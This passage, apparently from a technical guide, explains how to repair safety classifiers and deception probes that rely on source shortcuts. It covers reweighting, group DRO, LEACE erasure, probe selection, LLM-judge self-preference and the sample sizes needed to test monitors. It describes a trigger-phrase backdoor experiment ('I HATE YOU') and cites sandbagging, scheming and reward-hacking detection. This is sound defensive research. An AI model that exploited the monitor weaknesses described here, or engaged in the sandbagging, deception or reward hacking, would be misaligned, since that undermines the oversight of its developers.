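Zhu and colleagues tested how this bias affects training. They used a reward model to label pairs of responses by GPT-4o-mini and the Gemma model it overrated, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs. Qwen's score on an instruction-following test barely changed, from 72.1% to 72.3%. When they lowered the Gemma model's scores to match the human votes before training, it rose to 74.5%. The improvement is small and comes from one training run per condition, but it suggests that the reward model's preference for Gemma's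 style had made much of the original training ineffective.

The choice of authors can affect safety more than general ability. Wang and colleagues also trained models on preference pairs for general-purpose prompts, and the choice of authors made almost no difference to five tests of general ability. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 58% on these tests both when GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses and when the model itself wrote both responses in each pair. When the researchers applied the same two methods to the safety-related prompts, the first produced a model that gave harmful replies to 56% of the harmful requests, compared with 16% for the second. A developer who compared the methods only on general ability would have had no reason to prefer the second.

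Malik and colleagues found that training can work much worse if the reward model and the model in training have different lineages, even when the reward model scores well on benchmarks. A developer may therefore have to use a related reward model despite the risk of family preference, and watch for this during training. One way is to track features such as length, bold text and emojis, and have people compare responses from before and after training. If the reward and these features rise together but people don't prefer the new responses, the model has probably learned the style that the reward model scores highly.

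## Repairing a classifier and testing it again

The most dependable way to repair a source shortcut is to add examples of the combinations of source and harm that the training data lack. If that is too expensive, a developer can reweight the existing examples, change the training method, or remove information about the source from the classifier's activations. These alternatives need less new data, but they work only if the developer knows where the examples came from.

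### Adding the missing examples

If machines wrote most of the harmful examples and people wrote most of the harmless ones, the developer should add harmless machine text and harmful human text. Su and colleagues added harmless machine text when they retrained fake-news detectors on machine-written true articles. The new harmless machine text should come from the same models and kind of prompt as the harmful machine text.

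If the monitor is an ordinary language model, adding a warning about the shortcut to its instructions may not be enough. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that prompting didn't correct the reliance on misleading cues in models that answer questions about images. Fine-tuning on examples with many different misleading cues did help, even with cues that weren't in the training data. But as the share of these examples rose, accuracy on ordinary images fell, so a developer who adds many unusual combinations should check that the classifier still works on ordinary text.

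### Mixing in a few genuine examples

Spontaneous misbehaviour is rare, so probe developers often start with forced examples, in which someone else's text appears as the model's reply. They hope to add real cases as they catch them.

A small experiment tested how much a few genuine examples help. The experimenter instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to end its answer with "I HATE YOU" whenever a question contained a trigger phrase. The answers where it did so were the genuine harmful examples. The experimenter made the forced examples by adding the same words by hand to ordinary answers. The training set had 626 examples, half of them harmless, and the experimenter replaced up to 30 of the forced examples with genuine ones. All the harmful test examples were genuine.

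A probe that read only the first five tokens of each answer performed better when trained on five genuine harmful examples and five harmless ones than when trained on 313 harmless, 308 forced and five genuine ones. The hostile words came at the end of the forced examples, so the first five tokens had exactly the same activations as in a harmless answer, and labelling these examples harmful in effect gave the probe 308 wrong labels.

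When the probe averaged over the whole answer, it was perfect without any genuine examples, since it could simply detect the words. A second experiment used a larger Qwen model that answered incorrectly when it saw the trigger. Forced examples were again enough for a perfect probe at the final layer if it read the whole answer. Where forced examples weren't enough, adding a few genuine ones usually helped modestly.

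The genuine examples had a shortcut too, because the trigger phrase appeared in every harmful question and in none of the harmless ones. Real incidents could have the same problem if they all come from one task or one user. A developer who adds five incidents to the training set should also add harmless transcripts from the same tasks.

### Reweighting the examples

If every combination has at least some examples, the developer can give the rare ones more weight in training. The weight for an example with source s and label y is

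w(s, y) = P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y),

where P(s) and P(y) are the shares of examples with that source and that label, and P(s, y) is the share with both. The numerator is the share we would expect if source and label were independent. In the worked example with 1,000 texts, each source and each label accounts for half of the texts, so the weights are:

| Combination | Examples | Weight | Total weight |
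|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful machine text | 475 | 0.25 / 0.475 = 0.53 | 250 |
| Harmless machine text | 25 | 0.25 / 0.025 = 10 | 250 |
| Harmful human text | 25 | 0.25 / 0.025 = 10 | 250 |
| Harmless human text | 475 | 0.25 / 0.475 = 0.53 | 250 |

In training, the developer multiplies each example's loss by its weight. Source no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so its contribution to the log-odds falls from 2.94 to zero.

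The price is that the result now depends heavily on 50 texts. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / (950 × 0.53² + 50 × 10²) = 1,000,000 / 5,263 ≈ 190,

using the unrounded weight of 0.526. Estimates from the weighted data are about as noisy as estimates from 190 equally weighted texts. Collecting even a few more of the rare examples helps a lot. With 100 more of each rare combination, the weights become 0.63 and 2.4, and the effective sample size rises to about 790. The developer has added only 200 texts but gained the equivalent of 600.

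Reweighting can't help if a combination has no examples. P(s, y) is then zero, so the weight is undefined, and the data contain no information about what such texts look like. The first fake-news experiment had this problem because its training data included no machine-written true articles.

Reweighting can also fail when a large neural network memorises the training data. Once the network fits all 1,000 examples almost perfectly, the loss on each one is close to zero, so multiplying some of those losses by 10 makes little difference.

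### Training for the worst group

Instead of fixing the weights in advance, *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) adjusts them during training. It aims to minimise the average loss of whichever group is currently doing worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical algorithm:

1. Divide the training examples into groups, one for each combination of source and label, and give each group the same weight.
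2. Take an example and calculate the classifier's loss on it.
3. Multiply the weight of that example's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale all the weights to sum to 1. Groups with high losses gain weight.
4. Update the classifier as usual, but scale the size of the update by the group's weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and stop before the classifier has memorised the training data.

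Sagawa and colleagues tested this on three tasks with known shortcuts. In the language task, which is the one Gururangan and colleagues studied, words such as "never" suggest a contradiction. The table shows accuracy on the worst group:

| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Equal weight for each group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds | Background | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
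| Blond or dark hair | Gender | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the language task, reweighting did slightly worse than ordinary training. Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 11 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by only 1.4 points.

The last step of the algorithm is essential. When the researchers trained the hair classifiers until they fitted the training data perfectly, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. A strong penalty on large weights raised group DRO's accuracy to 86.7%. For the language model, BERT, the penalty didn't help, but stopping training early did.

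*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that group DRO requires every training and validation example to be assigned to a group. The method also works badly if many of one group's labels are wrong, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Suppose 30% of the labels for harmless machine text are wrong. Unless the classifier memorises the errors, its average loss on that group can't fall below 0.61, while guessing gives 0.69. Group DRO will therefore keep adding weight to the group even though the classifier can't do any better on it.

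Most of the evidence on text tasks comes from old models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares several newer methods of this kind, but uses BERT for its language tasks. It is uncertain how much these methods would help a guard built on a recent language model.

### Removing information about the source

A developer can also try to make the source unrecognisable to the classifier. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a way to do this during training, which *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) developed further. The network has a shared part that turns each text into a list of features, and two classifiers that read those features. One learns to predict harm and the other learns to predict the source. The method multiplies the source classifier's training signal by −λ, where λ is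 a positive constant, before passing it back to the shared part. The shared part therefore learns features that help to predict harm and make the source harder to predict.

*LEACE* (2023) removes source information from activations after training, so it suits probes. It has three steps:

1. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated.
2. Find the direction in which the average machine text differs from the average human text, and remove it.
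3. Undo the rescaling.

The two sources then have the same average activations. The paper proves that no linear classifier can predict the source better than a constant guess if and only if these averages are equal. In its test, a classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's activations for their biographies. Removing gender information from the activations lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3% and cut the typical gap in recall between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158. A developer who retrains a probe after using LEACE should measure the effect of the source again.

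These methods can vary a lot in how completely they remove a property. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tried to erase information about answer correctness from five language models. A method called RLACE reduced a classifier's AUROC to chance in all five. After 32 rounds of another method, INLP, the AUROC was still 0.72 to 0.75 in the three larger models.

### What erasure costs when source and harm go together

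If harmful text is more common in one source, removing the source also distorts the harm score. The reason is simple algebra, which He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, turned into a general proof. After LEACE, any linear score must have the same average for machine and human text. In the worked example, 95% of machine texts and 5% of human texts are harmful. Suppose harmful texts score d points higher than harmless ones from the same source, and harmless texts average m_machine and m_human. Equal averages require

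m_machine + 0.95d = m_human + 0.05d,

so m_machine = m_human − 0.9d. The classifier has to subtract 0.9d from every machine text to cancel the fact that most machine texts are harmful. A harmful machine text then scores only 0.1d above a harmless human text on average, while a harmful human text scores 1.9d above a harmless machine text.

How much this matters depends on where operators use the classifier. If it screens the output of a single AI system, the penalty is the same for every text, so a new threshold fixes the problem. If it filters a website where people and machines both post, a single threshold will work badly. Suppose the classifier ranks harmful text above harmless text 85% of the time within each source, and the scores are normally distributed with equal spread. Because of the penalty, it will rank harmful machine text above harmless human text only 54% of the time.

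Erasure can also remove real evidence of harm if the same features indicate both source and harm, and a new threshold won't bring that back. He and colleagues measured both kinds of loss on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to remove was a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. They also tested a variant of LEACE that removes the difference between tube and no tube separately within each diagnosis, so that it doesn't mistake signs of the diagnosis for signs of the tube. These are the AUROCs:

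| What the classifier detects | Original | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, all images | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, images without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The first two rows are for linear classifiers. In the second row no image has a tube, so the fall from 0.886 to 0.808 is a real loss in the ability to recognise the disease. The variant avoided most of the damage while hiding the tube about equally well. Neither method hid the tube completely, because the classifiers in the last row could still detect it using nonlinear patterns. A cruder method, which subtracts the average difference between images with and without a tube, made the tube easier for nonlinear classifiers to detect among images with the same diagnosis.

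The variant needs examples of all four combinations, but only 170 of the 19,237 X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, which made one of its two directions hard to estimate. In a second test, on 85 pairs of facial attributes, the variant reduced the damage mainly where the association was strong, and the overall improvement wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For a safety classifier, balancing or reweighting the data before fitting ordinary LEACE should also avoid the forced penalty, since both averages would then be computed from text with the same share of harmful examples.

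### Choosing a better probe

Developers can sometimes reduce a probe's reliance on source without erasing anything. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) trained many probes on data where the target concept was correlated with a nuisance attribute, such as occupation with gender. In three of four settings, probes with statistically equivalent AUROCs differed in their sensitivity to the nuisance, by up to several times. Choosing probes by both accuracy and sensitivity on development data reduced this sensitivity and lowered accuracy slightly. This method requires source labels but no edited texts, so it is an easy one to try first.

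A second approach is to restrict which parts of the activations a probe can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) did this using *principal components*, the directions in which the activations vary most. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. For each of the top 100 components, a language model read the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described how the two groups differed, and rated how likely that difference was to apply elsewhere. The researchers ran this twice, kept the 19 components that got the highest rating both times, and trained a new probe on those alone.

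On false reports about insider trading, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881. A search that used labelled test data to choose the components reached 0.929, so the method closed 78% of the gap without such data. On sandbagging, the AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, which closed 25% of the gap. Choosing the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both. The original probe relied most on components that didn't transfer, as we would expect if it had learned features specific to role-play. But the study covers only one model and one training set, and 0.662 is too low for a useful sandbagging monitor.

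Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, changed the instructions used to train the probe. They wrote pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 types of deception, such as concealment and bluffing, and trained a targeted probe for Gemma 2 9B on each pair. Across ten test sets, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single targeted probe, chosen on separate validation data, averaged 0.721. Picking the best targeted probe for each test set raised the average to 0.797.

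The last figure is too optimistic, because the researchers used the test results to pick the probes. To check this, they used half of each test set to choose a probe and the other half to rank all 16. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so part of the advantage is real. On synthetic data where the type of deception was known in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

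The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, which Natarajan and colleagues take as evidence that the probes detect the intent to deceive. We would expect the same result if the probes detect the instructions, since only the instruction distinguished the deceptive training examples from the honest ones. A targeted probe may be worth using against a specific threat, but it still needs the test by von Klinski and colleagues, in which the true and false replies follow the same prompt.

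Feng and colleagues made a similar repair to a whole language model by removing the guard components that respond to refusals. Their method also requires examples of the error, so it can only fix shortcuts that someone has already found.

### Hiding the author from a judge

If an LLM judge favours its own writing, rewriting the text before the judge sees it might help. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on reading-comprehension questions. They looked at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and another model's was right, and had a third model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Human annotators saw no difference in quality. These are the results for four of the judges:

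| Judge | Right verdicts before | Right verdicts after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

The replacement made the judges more accurate in cases where their own answer was wrong, but three of the four still chose that answer about two-thirds of the time. When the researchers included cases where the judge's answer was right, six of nine judges improved overall and DeepSeek-V3 got 2.8% worse.

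Mahbub and Feng also tried a more thorough disguise, in which each judge paraphrased the other model's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. The judges then favoured their own wrong answers more than before. With no difference in style left, they apparently chose the answer whose conclusion matched their own.

It is also unclear how much of the original problem was about authorship. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues repeated this experiment and three others with an extra control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses that answer just as often, it is bad at judging the question and isn't favouring itself. On the reading questions, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answer 35.3% of the time, but only 6.5 percentage points of this remained after the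 control. For two smaller judges, nothing remained. Across all four experiments, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

If that is right, hiding the author can fix only a small part of the problem. Rewriting also can't help a monitor that makes the same mistakes as the model it watches. Mahbub and Feng recommend never letting a model judge its own answers, which is simpler and avoids the risk that rewriting makes harmful text look milder.

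### Testing the repaired classifier

A repair can move the source cue instead of removing it, so the developer should choose a new threshold before measuring anything else. The developer should set it using harmless text from the system that the classifier will monitor, because the source can shift every score. At a false positive rate of 1%, only two texts in a sample of 200 harmless ones score above the threshold, which is too few to rely on. With 1,000 texts, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about 0.6 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 0.2.

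The developer should then report recall, the false positive rate and AUROC separately for each source. The test should include a source not used in the repair. For example, if the developer added harmless text from two language models, the test should include harmful and harmless text from a third. It should also include harmful examples elicited in a new way. If all the harmful training examples came from instructions to misbehave, the test could use models trained to misbehave or incidents from real use. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* tested in new environments but still relied on instructions to scheme. If the developer tries several repairs and picks the one with the best test score, they should measure its final performance on new examples.

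Small tests can look much more reassuring than they are. Suppose the classifier catches all 30 harmful texts from a new source. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest rate that we can't reject at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%.

So a perfect score on 30 cases is compatible with missing nearly one harmful text in ten. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases. The table shows how many harmful cases the developer needs to rule out a given miss rate:

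| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers apply to each source. Ruling out a 5% miss rate for four models takes 59 independent cases from each, or 236 in total, with no misses. Even a good classifier that misses 2% of cases would catch all 59 only 30% of the time, so it is better to plan a larger test that allows for a few misses.

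There usually aren't enough cases of natural misbehaviour by AI agents to measure a monitor's miss rate precisely. If a monitor caught all 103 of METR's natural reward-hacking runs, that would rule out a miss rate above about 3% for all the models together. But there are only about five runs per model on average, and a monitor that caught all five from one model could still be missing up to 45% of that model's reward hacking.
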